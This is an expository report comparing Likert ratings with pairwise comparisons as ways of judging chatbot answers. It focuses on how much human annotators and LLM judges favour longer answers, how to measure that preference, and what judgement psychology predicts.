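# Likert Ratings, Pairwise Comparisons and the Preference for Longer Answers

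## The two formats and how a preference for length is measured

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, so developers collect judgements of how good its answers are. The judge may be a person, usually a paid annotator, or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to do the annotator's job. Nearly all judgements take one of two forms. In a Likert rating, named after Rensis Likert, who published the technique in 1932, the judge scores one answer on a short ordered scale, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie.

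The two formats often produce conflicting judgements of the same answers. Both people and model judges also tend to favour longer answers, so a chatbot trained on their judgements may give answers that are too long. It is hard to establish whether this preference is stronger in one format than the other, because longer answers are often better and the two formats produce numbers in different units.

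### One prompt in both formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A short answer is "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." A long answer gives the same instruction, then adds another hundred words about egg size, eggs straight from the fridge and the reason for the cold water. In isolated rating, each annotator sees only one of the answers, and both answers might get 6 out of 7. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator sees both answers and can easily notice the difference in length. They may choose the long answer because the short one now seems to be missing the remark about fridge-cold eggs, or the short answer because the extra text is padding. Side-by-side rating combines the two formats: a judge sees both answers and scores each.

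In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers. Annotators rated each answer in isolation from 1 to 7, weighing accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement. In the comparisons, they chose "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". To compare the two formats, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, counting the higher-scoring answer as preferred and equal scores as a tie.

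That rule produces many ties. In 500 pairs that people judged, the converted ratings tied 40.8% of the time and the comparisons 30.9%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as the judge of about 42,000 pairs, the shares were 57.4% and 47.1%. For the comparisons behind the 47.1% figure, Bansal and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" whenever its verdict changed with the order, so a tie in such data can come from this recording rule rather than from a judgment that the two answers were equally good.

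### Why developers use both

A rating measures how good an answer is, while a comparison only picks a winner, which may be excellent or merely less bad. But some tasks are hard to rate, such as writing a poem about roses and a lake in Shakespearean style (Bansal and colleagues' example), and most people find it easier to pick the better of two such poems than to score one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) add in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that raters calibrate their scales differently, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 6. Comparisons can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

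The two formats also differ in cost. Rating five answers to a prompt takes five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, each of which they had to run twice.

Developers use both ratings and comparisons to train reward models, which give any answer a single score, with a different training objective for each format. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its outputs. Bansal and colleagues used each kind of reward model to pick the best of 64 candidate answers, then evaluated the results in both formats. Large public tests tend to use comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. AlpacaEval, a cheaper automatic benchmark, uses a GPT-4 model to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions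 with those of a baseline model, and reports the chatbot's win rate. If one format favours length more than the other, the choice of format will affect both what a chatbot learns to write and how it ranks.

### Length, verbosity, density and quality

Length is a count of words, characters or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Verbosity is length beyond what the prompt calls for. The long answer about eggs is verbose for someone who is already cooking, but may not be for someone who wants to know why the last egg went wrong. Information density is the amount of relevant content per word, and quality is how well the answer meets the criterion the judge must apply. Adding a useful paragraph increases length and quality and may leave density unchanged, while repeating a paragraph increases length and lowers density without improving quality.

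Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate some of these. They generated several versions of GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and had GPT-4 compare each version with the ordinary answer. Three copies of an ordinary answer pasted together, which add length but nothing new, lost to the original more often than they won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the originals. Answers GPT-4 gave when asked to be thorough beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length raises win rates mainly through "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the instruction).

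This is decent evidence that GPT-4 was not judging by word count alone. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 did not unduly favor longer answers, because any reader would notice text pasted three times, but some would miss fluent padding. The experiment also used only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether ratings would have come out differently.

A raw correlation between length and success is hard to interpret. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the benchmark's baseline, a GPT-4 model, had a 22.9% win rate against its ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible. Some of that 41-point difference is presumably credit for the added detail rather than for length itself.

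### An effect at fixed quality

In this report, length sensitivity is how much a judgement changes when an answer gets longer but its quality stays the same. The format effect is the length sensitivity of comparisons minus that of ratings, so it is positive when length helps an answer more in comparisons than in ratings.

The condition on quality is needed even when both formats are used to judge the same pairs. Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 70% of pairs. Judges who always pick the better answer will favour the longer one in 70% of pairs. If judges using a noisier format pick the better answer only 75% of the time, they will favour the longer one in 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 60%, of pairs. Neither format has any length sensitivity, but the more accurate one looks more biased because its judges favour the longer answer ten percentage points more often.

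One remedy is to edit the answers. Tripathi and colleagues call a judgement distorted if it changes when an answer gains a feature irrelevant to the criterion, even though the answer still meets that criterion equally well. One feature they add is prolixity. In part of their work, the criterion is whether an answer obeys formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A few lines of code can confirm that an edit hasn't changed quality, though only on that narrow criterion. The prolix versions also use fancier vocabulary, so they differ from the originals in more than length.

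For attributes that no program can check, researchers resort to asking a language model to rewrite the answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard definition of a causal effect to reward models. If Y(1) is a long version of a response to prompt X, Y(0) a short version identical in every other respect, and R the reward, then the effect of length is the average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)). But a rewriting model also makes unrequested changes. It fixes typos, for instance, and a reward model may score the text higher for that alone. *RATE* therefore rewrites twice. It turns a long response into a short one, turns the short one back into a long one, and compares the two rewrites, so that both have had the same unrequested changes.

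Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on a classifier that scores film reviews as positive or negative, and whose scores should not depend on length. When they selected reviews so that the long ones tended to be positive, the naive estimate of length's effect (the average score of long texts minus the average score of short ones) was large, while the double-rewriting estimate was close to zero. On leading reward models, the naive estimates for length were again much larger than the double-rewriting ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in rewards may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement.

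That seems to go somewhat too far. Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, but with length they probably do, because a model drops content when it shortens a text and invents content when it lengthens one. The authors concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective. Still, the basic warning applies to every uncontrolled correlation between length and score, in either format.

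### Estimating length sensitivity by regression

The alternative to editing answers is to leave them as they are and adjust for length statistically. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a framework that covers both formats. All its data are simulated, so it offers a method but no findings about actual judges.

For ratings they use ordered logistic regression. The model assumes that the judge's opinion of an answer falls somewhere on a continuous hidden scale, and that a series of cutpoints chops this scale into the scores that appear in the data. With a term for length, it reads

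logit P(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − φ, where φ = β₀ + β₁(judge) + β₂(chatbot) + β₃ × length.

Here logit p is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and cⱼ is the cutpoint between score j and the next one up. A positive β₃ means that longer answers are higher on the hidden scale. The worked examples in *Skewed Score* cover only judges, chatbots and test questions, but the framework allows length as another predictor.

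For comparisons the outcome is simply whether the first answer won, and the model is

logit P(first answer wins) = β₀ + β₁(pair of chatbots) + β₂(judge) + β₃(judge) × length difference.

Each judge has a separate β₃, and the model treats these as draws from a common distribution to estimate the average preference for length and how much judges vary around it. If β₃ is 0.4 per 100 tokens and everything else is equal, an answer with 100 extra tokens wins about 60% of the time.

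The regression adjusts for each chatbot's average quality but not for the quality of individual answers. A positive β₃ therefore does not show that the judge selects longer outputs regardless of quality, although Dubois, Coppock and colleagues interpret it that way in their simulated comparisons. If a chatbot writes at length when it knows the subject and briefly when it does not, its long answers will win on merit and raise β₃. To estimate the effect of length itself, the regression needs an independent measure of each answer's quality, or pairs edited to hold quality constant. For ratings, it also needs a term for the prompt, because isolated ratings pool prompts that call for different lengths, whereas two answers in a comparison share a prompt.

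AlpacaEval uses a regression of this kind to adjust its win rates for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fit its verdicts with terms for the chatbot, the difficulty of each instruction and the length difference. The length term levels off, on the assumption that the five-hundredth extra word matters less than the fiftieth. They then set that term to zero to estimate the win rate the chatbot would have had if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Before the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be verbose; afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment clearly improves the benchmark, but it overcorrects as an estimate of bias, because setting the term to zero also removes whatever the chatbot gained by putting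 more information into its longer answers.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression adjustment also works only if a chatbot has produced both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval does not check this. One chatbot in that paper wrote an average of 1,883 more characters per answer than the starting model. If it rarely wrote short answers, its corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

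### A common unit

The two values of β₃ cannot be compared directly, even when both regressions have proper controls. Likert points per hundred words, a cruder measure, also cannot be compared directly with a slope in log-odds.

Likert points are unevenly spaced on the hidden scale underlying the ratings. In one of the simulated examples in *Skewed Score*, neighbouring cutpoints on a ten-point scale lie 0.62 units apart near the top and 1.82 units apart further down. The same shift on the hidden scale can therefore change a rating by a whole point in one region and hardly at all in another. A slope measured in points also depends on whether the scale runs to 5, 7 or 10.

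The slope from an ordered logistic regression avoids those problems and is also in log-odds, but it isn't directly comparable with the slope from the comparison model. The rating model estimates the odds that one answer clears a cutpoint, while the comparison model estimates the odds that one answer beats another. Each regression also sets its unit by the amount of random variation in the judgements, and a comparison includes variation in the reactions to two answers. If a judge reacted in exactly the same way in both formats, and compared answers by having a fresh reaction to each and picking the higher, the slope in the comparison model would be about two-thirds of the slope in the rating model for small effects. The difference between the two coefficients would then look like a format effect, even though there was none.

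The longer-win rate, the share of pairs in which the longer answer comes out ahead, is simpler and can be computed in both formats. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the AlpacaEval documentation, reports rates from pairwise comparisons of 0.64 for human annotators and 0.68 for the benchmark's GPT-4 judge, counting only pairs whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters. These are raw rates. The same page reports that a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single annotator. Either the annotators were biased toward length or the longer answers were mostly better, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

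When two answers are equally good, a judge with no length sensitivity should favour the longer one as often as the shorter. Length sensitivity is therefore the distance from 50% of the rate at which the longer answer wins. The format effect is that win rate under pairwise comparisons minus the win rate under Likert ratings. These definitions do not yet account for ties.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of equally good answers, the longer answer wins 60 of the pairwise comparisons and the shorter wins 40. With the converted ratings, the longer answer wins 30 times, the shorter wins 20 times, and the two tie 50 times.

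| | Longer wins | Shorter wins | Ties | Rate over all pairs | Rate with ties as halves | Rate over decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ratings | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 55% | 60% |

Depending on the column, the ratings show a preference for length that is far weaker than in the comparisons, slightly weaker, or equally strong. The rate over all pairs is the least defensible measure because it counts a tie as a loss for the longer answer. The shorter answer wins only 20% of all pairs, so the same method would also show a bias against shorter answers. The rate over decided pairs assumes that the tied pairs would have split 60 to 40 like the rest. Counting each tie as half a win assumes that they would have split evenly. This is right if the judge was indifferent, but it understates the preference if the judge had a slight one that the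 scale was too coarse to record.

Sampling error is also a problem with 100 pairs. The standard error is about 5 points for the rate from comparisons and 3.5 points for the rate from ratings when ties count as half, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

A fitted rating model can help decide how to count ties. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues recommend simulating scores from the model to see what an effect on the hidden scale amounts to in practice, and the same can be done for pairs. Take a three-point scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1, a short answer at 0 and a long answer at 0.6, where the difference is due to length alone. Independent ratings of the two will favour the long answer in about 41% of pairs and the short one in 24%, and tie in 35%. The longer-win rate is then 41% over all pairs, 59% with ties counted as halves and 63% over decided pairs. If the judge compared the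 same reactions directly, without first rounding them to a score, the long answer would win 60% of the time. Counting ties as halves comes closest to that figure here, though the gap would be wider with a coarser scale or a larger effect. It is the most sensible default for comparing the two formats, provided that the counts of wins, losses and ties are reported with it.

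## What judgement research and measurement theory predict

Psychologists were comparing ratings with choices decades before either was used to grade chatbots. Their subjects priced dictionaries and chose microwave ovens, so the findings are not direct evidence about answer length, but they suggest several ways in which the format could affect the preference for longer answers. Some would make comparisons reward length more than ratings do, and others would make them reward it less. Rounding and the ends of the rating scale can also make the two formats look different when the judge's preference for length is the same in both.

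### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of about $24 for the like-new one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The $4 difference could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the change in relative offers between seeing one and seeing both was far too large to be chance.

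Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which each person judges one option, from joint evaluation, in which each person judges both side by side. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, so the price they give a dictionary seen alone depends mostly on its cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can easily tell that 20,000 entries is better than 10,000. Hsee's general claim, the evaluability hypothesis, is that attributes that are hard to judge alone gain weight in joint evaluation relative to attributes that are easy to judge alone.

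If an answer's length is like the number of entries, it will help the answer more in pairwise comparisons than in isolated ratings. A second experiment more closely resembles a long answer with some padding. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to price dinnerware in a clearance sale. The small set had 24 intact pieces, and the large set had the same 24 plus six good cups, one good saucer and nine broken pieces. Students who saw one set offered $32.69 for the small one and $23.25 for the large one. Students who saw both offered $29.70 for the small set and $32.03 for the large one.

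A long answer may likewise contain everything in the short one, plus some useful extra sentences and a few poor ones. An annotator who sees it alone marks it down for the poor sentences, while one who sees both answers notices that the short one has less in it. The parallel works for harmless padding, which a reader can skip. It works less well for errors, because a buyer can see which saucers are broken and throw them away, but a reader may not know which sentence is wrong.

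### How well people judge length on its own

All of this depends on length being hard to judge alone, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. One comes from another experiment in *Less Is Better*. Students who saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for seven ounces in an overfilled small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces in an underfilled large cup. Those who saw both servings offered more for the eight ounces ($1.85) than for the seven ($1.56). Students found it hard to judge the number of ounces alone, but they could easily judge fullness because the cup gave them a reference point.

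A prompt similarly lets a rater see, without a second answer, that 150 words on boiling an egg is a lot. It is harder to notice what an answer leaves out without another to compare it with. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, quote a similar suggestion that Marsh made in 1984 about students' ratings of their lecturers. In the "Dr. Fox" studies, students gave higher ratings to expressive lecturers who taught little than to dull lecturers who covered the material in depth. Marsh thought that students could judge expressiveness in isolation, from long experience of lecturers, but needed a comparison to judge how much a lecture had covered.

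On this reading, comparisons give more weight to coverage than Likert ratings do, and they favour length only to the extent that it adds coverage or seems to. Much of the extra credit that long answers get in comparisons would then be deserved. Among answers of equal quality, length would have an effect only by making an answer seem to cover more.

The evaluability hypothesis also depends on people knowing whether more of an attribute is better or worse. More entries make a better dictionary, but some readers count extra words against an answer. So the hypothesis predicts only that comparisons will amplify whatever view of length the judge already has, rather than always favour longer answers.

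Experience should also shrink the effect. In an experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students rated an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score. When they knew nothing about the exam, raising the score from 1,100 to 1,400 increased the average rating from 5.13 to 5.84. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average rose from 3.04 to 8.30. An annotator on their first day is somewhat like the students who knew nothing about the exam, but after 500 answers they have a fair idea of how long answers tend to be. They may also remember the last few answers, which makes even an isolated rating partly a comparison. A model judge that scores each answer in a fresh conversation can't remember earlier answers, though it may have learned typical lengths in training.

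Researchers could easily test the premise by asking annotators how clear an idea they have of what an answer's length, completeness and correctness are each worth. In a study of job applicants, Hsee asked subjects this question about each attribute, on a scale from 1 to 4. They averaged 3.7 for the applicant's grades and 2.1 for the number of programs the applicant had written in an obscure computer language, and the number of programs gained weight in joint evaluation. The question about correctness matters because the hypothesis is about how hard the attributes are to judge relative to each other. When Hsee described two televisions by a pair of scores that meant nothing to the students, there was no reversal. If annotators also cannot judge a technical answer's correctness without another answer to compare it with, a comparison should help them judge correctness as much as length.

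A larger effect in comparisons also does not show that comparisons are the biased format. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging is reliable. In Hsee's dinnerware experiment, joint evaluation led to the right judgement. But Hsee also imagines a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends one of them to readers, who will see only that version and would have enjoyed the other more. Most chatbot users also read one answer at a time, so an annotator who compares two answers may reward an extra paragraph that no user would have missed.

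### Seeing both answers or picking a winner

Hsee and colleagues distinguish the evaluation mode, joint or separate, from the evaluation scale, the kind of response people give, but many experiments change both at once. In the study that first showed a reversal between joint and separate evaluation, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people about ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When people chose between two settlements, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% found $500 each more acceptable. The reversal could have come from seeing both settlements together or from choosing instead of rating.

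*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, a study of gambles, separately varied whether people chose a gamble or named a selling price for it, and whether they saw the gambles in pairs or one at a time. Preferences depended on whether people saw the gambles together, and were the same for choosing and pricing.

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, found that how people are asked to respond can matter too. Their subjects always saw several products at once. Those who chose one tended to favour cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one tended to favour better brands, such as a $179 Panasonic. The researchers argue that people choosing a product give more weight to attributes they can compare quickly and precisely, like price, while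 people rating products give more weight to attributes that mean more on their own, like a brand name.

Length is one of the quickest things to compare between two answers. If the microwave result carries over, length will affect comparisons even more than it affects side-by-side ratings, although the direction of the effect again depends on whether the judge likes long answers. If the gamble result carries over, side-by-side ratings and comparisons will agree with each other and differ from isolated ratings. Testing these predictions would require using all three formats on the same answers.

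### The most important attribute

Older research suggests the opposite. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choice with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. One problem involved two candidates for an engineering job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people who were asked to choose picked A, but those who did the matching task typically filled in numbers that implied a preference for B. This is an example of the prominence effect, in which the attribute people consider most important, here technical skill, counts for more in choice than in matching.

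Correctness is presumably the most important attribute for most prompts. Suppose a long answer scores one point lower than a short one on correctness but a point and a half higher on apparent thoroughness. If raters weight the two attributes equally when they rate each answer, the long answer gets the higher rating. If they double the weight on correctness when they choose between the answers, the short one wins the comparison. Comparisons would then reward length less than ratings do.

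Rating, however, is a different task from matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several ways of responding. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they did matching or named a cash equivalent. Rating scales fell in between. The prominence effect should therefore produce a smaller difference between pairwise comparisons and Likert ratings than between choice and matching, and also asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer should not remove the effect.

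*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the effect arises because people give the prominent attribute more weight when they are telling options apart than when they are making them equal. A pairwise comparison is a task of telling options apart. An isolated rating is neither kind of task, so the theory gives little basis for predicting how heavily a lone rater will weigh correctness. The paper defines the prominent attribute as the most important or the most salient one. For an annotator who cannot check the facts, length may well be the most salient difference between two answers, and the theory would then predict that pairwise comparison favours length instead of correctness.

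Prominence is also hard to detect in pairs of equal quality. If two answers are equally correct, the judge must choose on some other basis, perhaps length, however much weight correctness has. Pairs in which the longer answer is less correct are more informative. Evaluability and prominence could both affect judgements. Comparisons would then favour the longer answer more than ratings do when both answers are correct, and less than ratings do when the longer answer contains an error that the judge can see.

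### Shortcuts under load

Comparing two long answers is more work than rating one. Jeong, Park and colleagues argue in *The Comparative Trap* (2024) that comparisons push model judges towards superficial features, and they cite research on human decisions in support. In their account, Payne and others showed in the 1970s that people simplify complex decisions by attending to only part of the information, and Wright showed that distraction leads people to overlook important evidence or rely on irrelevant evidence. Their example is a job interviewer who chooses the more fluent speaker over the better engineer.

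The argument is plausible for people. By the end of a second 600-word answer, an annotator may have forgotten the details of the first but will still know which was longer. Length would then influence comparisons more than ratings, and most of all when both answers are long. It is less clear that choosing between two answers is a complex decision in the sense of that research. A tired annotator could also use other shortcuts, such as rejecting whichever answer contains the first obvious mistake.

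The analogy is weaker for models. A language model processes every word of both answers, so it does not skim as a tired person does. Jeong and colleagues had model judges list the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. Those judges had found the relevant evidence but given it too little weight, which is not what Wright's distracted decision makers did.

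If load were the cause, letting a model reason at length before its verdict should improve accuracy. Jeong and colleagues tested this on answers written to look good while disobeying the prompt, and long reasoning lowered accuracy for most of the models. Accuracy rose for all the models when they wrote notes on each answer separately before comparing the two. These results fit a problem with seeing the answers together better than a shortage of capacity. However, the misleading answers had many kinds of surface appeal, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about length, though it does test the effect of format.

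### Ties from rounding

Even if format had no effect on what judges think, it would still affect what they can express. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the longer one is 0.2 points higher on the judge's hidden scale only because of its length. Suppose also that there is no random error and that each rating is the hidden value rounded to the nearest whole number. If the short answer is at 5.4 and the longer one at 5.6, they get a 5 and a 6. If they are at 5.6 and 5.8, both get a 6.

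If hidden values lie evenly along the scale, a rounding boundary falls between the two answers in 20% of pairs. The longer answer therefore gets the higher rating in 20% of pairs and ties in the other 80%. In a forced choice, the longer answer wins every pair, although the length sensitivity is 0.2 points in both formats.

If each tie counts as half a win, the longer answer's win rate is 60% with ratings and 100% with comparisons, so that default fails badly when there is no noise. Ratings differ by one point in 20% of pairs and are equal in the rest, so the average difference is 0.2 points, which is correct. The forced choice does not measure the size of the effect, since the longer answer would win every time even if its advantage were 0.002 points.

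Real judges are noisy. Suppose each reading of an answer adds an independent, normally distributed error to the answer's hidden value, and in a comparison the judge picks the answer with the higher total. The table shows the results for the same 0.2-point advantage.

| Standard deviation of error, in points | Ratings: longer / tie / shorter | Ratings, ties as halves | Ratings, decided pairs only | Forced choice |
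|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 80% / 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 26% / 68% / 6% | 60% | 81% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 35% / 47% / 18% | 58% | 66% | 61% |
| 1 | 42% / 27% / 31% | 55% | 57% | 56% |

Noise breaks up ties and pulls the forced choice towards 50%. When ties are counted as halves, the spurious format effect falls from 40 points to less than one as noise increases. Leaving ties out causes an error in the opposite direction, and at low noise it makes ratings look more biased towards length than comparisons. The upper rows, where noise is low, are most relevant to model judges, which can run with little randomness and which gave tied ratings more often than people did in Bansal and colleagues' data.

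Now suppose the judge can call a tie, and does so whenever the two answers seem less than half a point apart. With no noise, every comparison in this example ends in a tie, while ratings still favour the longer answer in 20% of pairs, so ratings now look like the more biased format. With an error of 0.5 points, the longer answer wins 34% of comparisons, ties 50% and loses 16%. Counting ties as halves, that is 59% for the longer answer, almost the same as with ratings. A format effect that appears only when researchers forbid ties is therefore probably due to resolution, meaning how small a difference each format can record.

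Finer scores are another way to check whether rounding explains a result. On their set of misleading answers, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model judge assigned to it, instead of using the single score the judge gave. This produces fractional scores and very few ties, so rounding is unlikely to explain what they found there.

### Ceilings, standards and written criteria

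The rounding model left out the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, every answer with a hidden value above 6.5 gets a 7, however far above it is. If both answers are that good in half of all pairs, the share of pairs in which the longer one is rated higher falls from 20% to 10% in the noise-free case. This ceiling also lowers the average difference, from 0.2 points to 0.1, which rounding alone does not do. Pairwise comparisons have no ceiling, so they can still separate two excellent answers, and for that reason alone they will seem to favour length more. Researchers can check for this by looking at the middle of the scale, where the gap between the formats should be smaller than at the top.

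Differences in strictness between annotators cancel out when the same person compares two answers, but add noise when different people rate each answer separately. In the table above, an error of 0.5 points in comparisons and 1 point in ratings gives longer-win rates of 61% and 55% respectively, although the length sensitivity is again the same. Having one annotator rate both answers at different times, or subtracting each annotator's average score, removes most of this difference. Neither step helps if some annotators want detail and others want brevity. Their opposing preferences average out to roughly zero in both formats, which hides them.

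Besides reminding annotators of what matters, written criteria can help them judge whether a value is good or bad. In one of Hsee's experiments, which Hsee and colleagues report in full, 202 subjects priced two CD changers, one with 5 discs and 0.003% distortion and the other with 20 discs and 0.01% distortion. All knew that less distortion meant better sound. Subjects who saw only one machine offered $212 for the low-distortion machine and $256 for the 20-disc machine, while those who saw both reversed the order, offering $228 and $204. Hsee told another group that most machines had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. In that group the low-distortion machine drew the higher offers either way, with $222 against $177 from subjects who saw one machine and $222 against $186 from those who saw both.

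The extra sentence mostly changed the separate prices, particularly the price of the machine with 20 discs, which fell by $79. A guideline that specifies how long a good answer ought to be should likewise change isolated ratings more than comparisons, bringing the results of the two formats closer together. A word limit in the prompt would have the same effect. A guideline to penalise unnecessary length is less useful to someone rating one answer, because it gives no length to compare the answer with.

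If a study tells raters to consider accuracy, coherence and brevity but tells people comparing answers only to pick the better one, any difference in length sensitivity could come from the instructions rather than the format. The same is true of model judges, whose prompts often differ in more than whether they request a rating or a choice.

### Predictions

| Mechanism | Effect on comparisons relative to ratings | Observation that would tell it apart |
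|---|---|---|
| Evaluability | Amplifies the judge's existing view of length, and rewards coverage more | Side-by-side ratings agree with comparisons, and the gap shrinks once raters know the usual range of lengths |
| Ease of comparison | Gives length more weight, for or against | A gap remains between side-by-side ratings and comparisons |
| Prominence | Rewards length less if correctness matters most, and more if length is the most salient difference | The gap is clearest when the longer answer is less correct |
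| Shortcuts under load | Rewards length more if length is the shortcut | The gap grows when both answers are long, and shrinks with more time to judge |
| Rounding | Makes forced choices look more sensitive to length, and can do the opposite when comparisons allow ties | Finer scores or a different tie rule remove the gap |
| Ceiling | Makes comparisons look more sensitive to length | The gap is largest among the best answers |
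| Differing strictness | Makes comparisons look more sensitive to length | The gap shrinks when one annotator rates both answers |
| Written criteria | Depends on what they say about length | A stated target length changes isolated ratings more than comparisons, and identical criteria narrow the gap |

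## People who rated and compared the same answers

The most direct test of these predictions is to have people rate and compare the same chatbot answers, then see whether longer answers do better in the ratings or the comparisons. At least three teams have collected both kinds of judgement, though none did so mainly to study length. Bansal and colleagues had one group rate answers individually and another compare them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people do both at different times. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two answers side by side and then choose between them, so their data cannot show how people judge an answer they see alone.

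### Reversals and ties

Bansal and colleagues recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirteen rated 1,000 answers, and the other 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs. Both answers in a pair came from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. Four workers judged each item. To get a single label for each answer, the researchers averaged three of the ratings and rounded to a whole number. For each comparison, they took the majority vote of three workers.

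The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of these pairs, and for 58% of the roughly 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) The researchers counted any mismatch between "response 1", "response 2" and "equal". Most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format, so the two formats favoured opposite responses in fewer than half of the pairs.

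| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Reversal | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In 14.2% of the human pairs, the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison favoured the other. These reversals make up 34% of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

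The ties are harder to interpret because some come from how the researchers collected and processed the judgements. If three raters give one answer 5, 5 and 5 and the other 5, 5 and 6, the averages are 5 and 5.33, and both round to 5. The workers who compared answers saw a tie option labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which presumably made ties rarer in that format. Workers also gave many answers the maximum rating of 7, so the ceiling described in the previous section would have hidden some differences between good answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely gave a 7, but it gave most answers a 5 or a 6, which produces ties just as easily.

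### Format or noise

Even the cases where ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers may be mostly due to chance. Two groups of people who compared the same pairs would also pick opposite winners in some of them, so the disagreement between formats should be compared with the disagreement between groups using the same format.

Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between workers by checking the fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45%). Switching between ratings and comparisons appears to reduce agreement no more than switching between workers does.

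Both figures are low. If ratings and comparisons had the same overall shares of wins and ties but were otherwise unrelated, they would score about 56%, and about 20% of pairs would be reversals. The two answers in a pair came from the same model, so the answers in many pairs were probably close in quality, and small errors in judgement could easily change the winner. The ratings fit this explanation. When both formats picked a winner, the two answers' ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they did not.

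That doesn't rule out a format effect, because the two agreement figures aren't quite comparable. The 63.1% is the agreement between two labels that each combine three people's judgements, while the 62.7% is the agreement between a combined label and a single person's. Combined labels are less noisy. If, say, any two workers' preferences correlate at 0.2, one worker's preferences will correlate at 0.29 with the average of three others, but two separate three-person averages will correlate at 0.43. With no format effect, the ratings and comparisons should therefore have agreed somewhat more often than 63.1%, although rounding the ratings would have lowered the figure. The right benchmark would have been a second panel of three workers comparing the same pairs.

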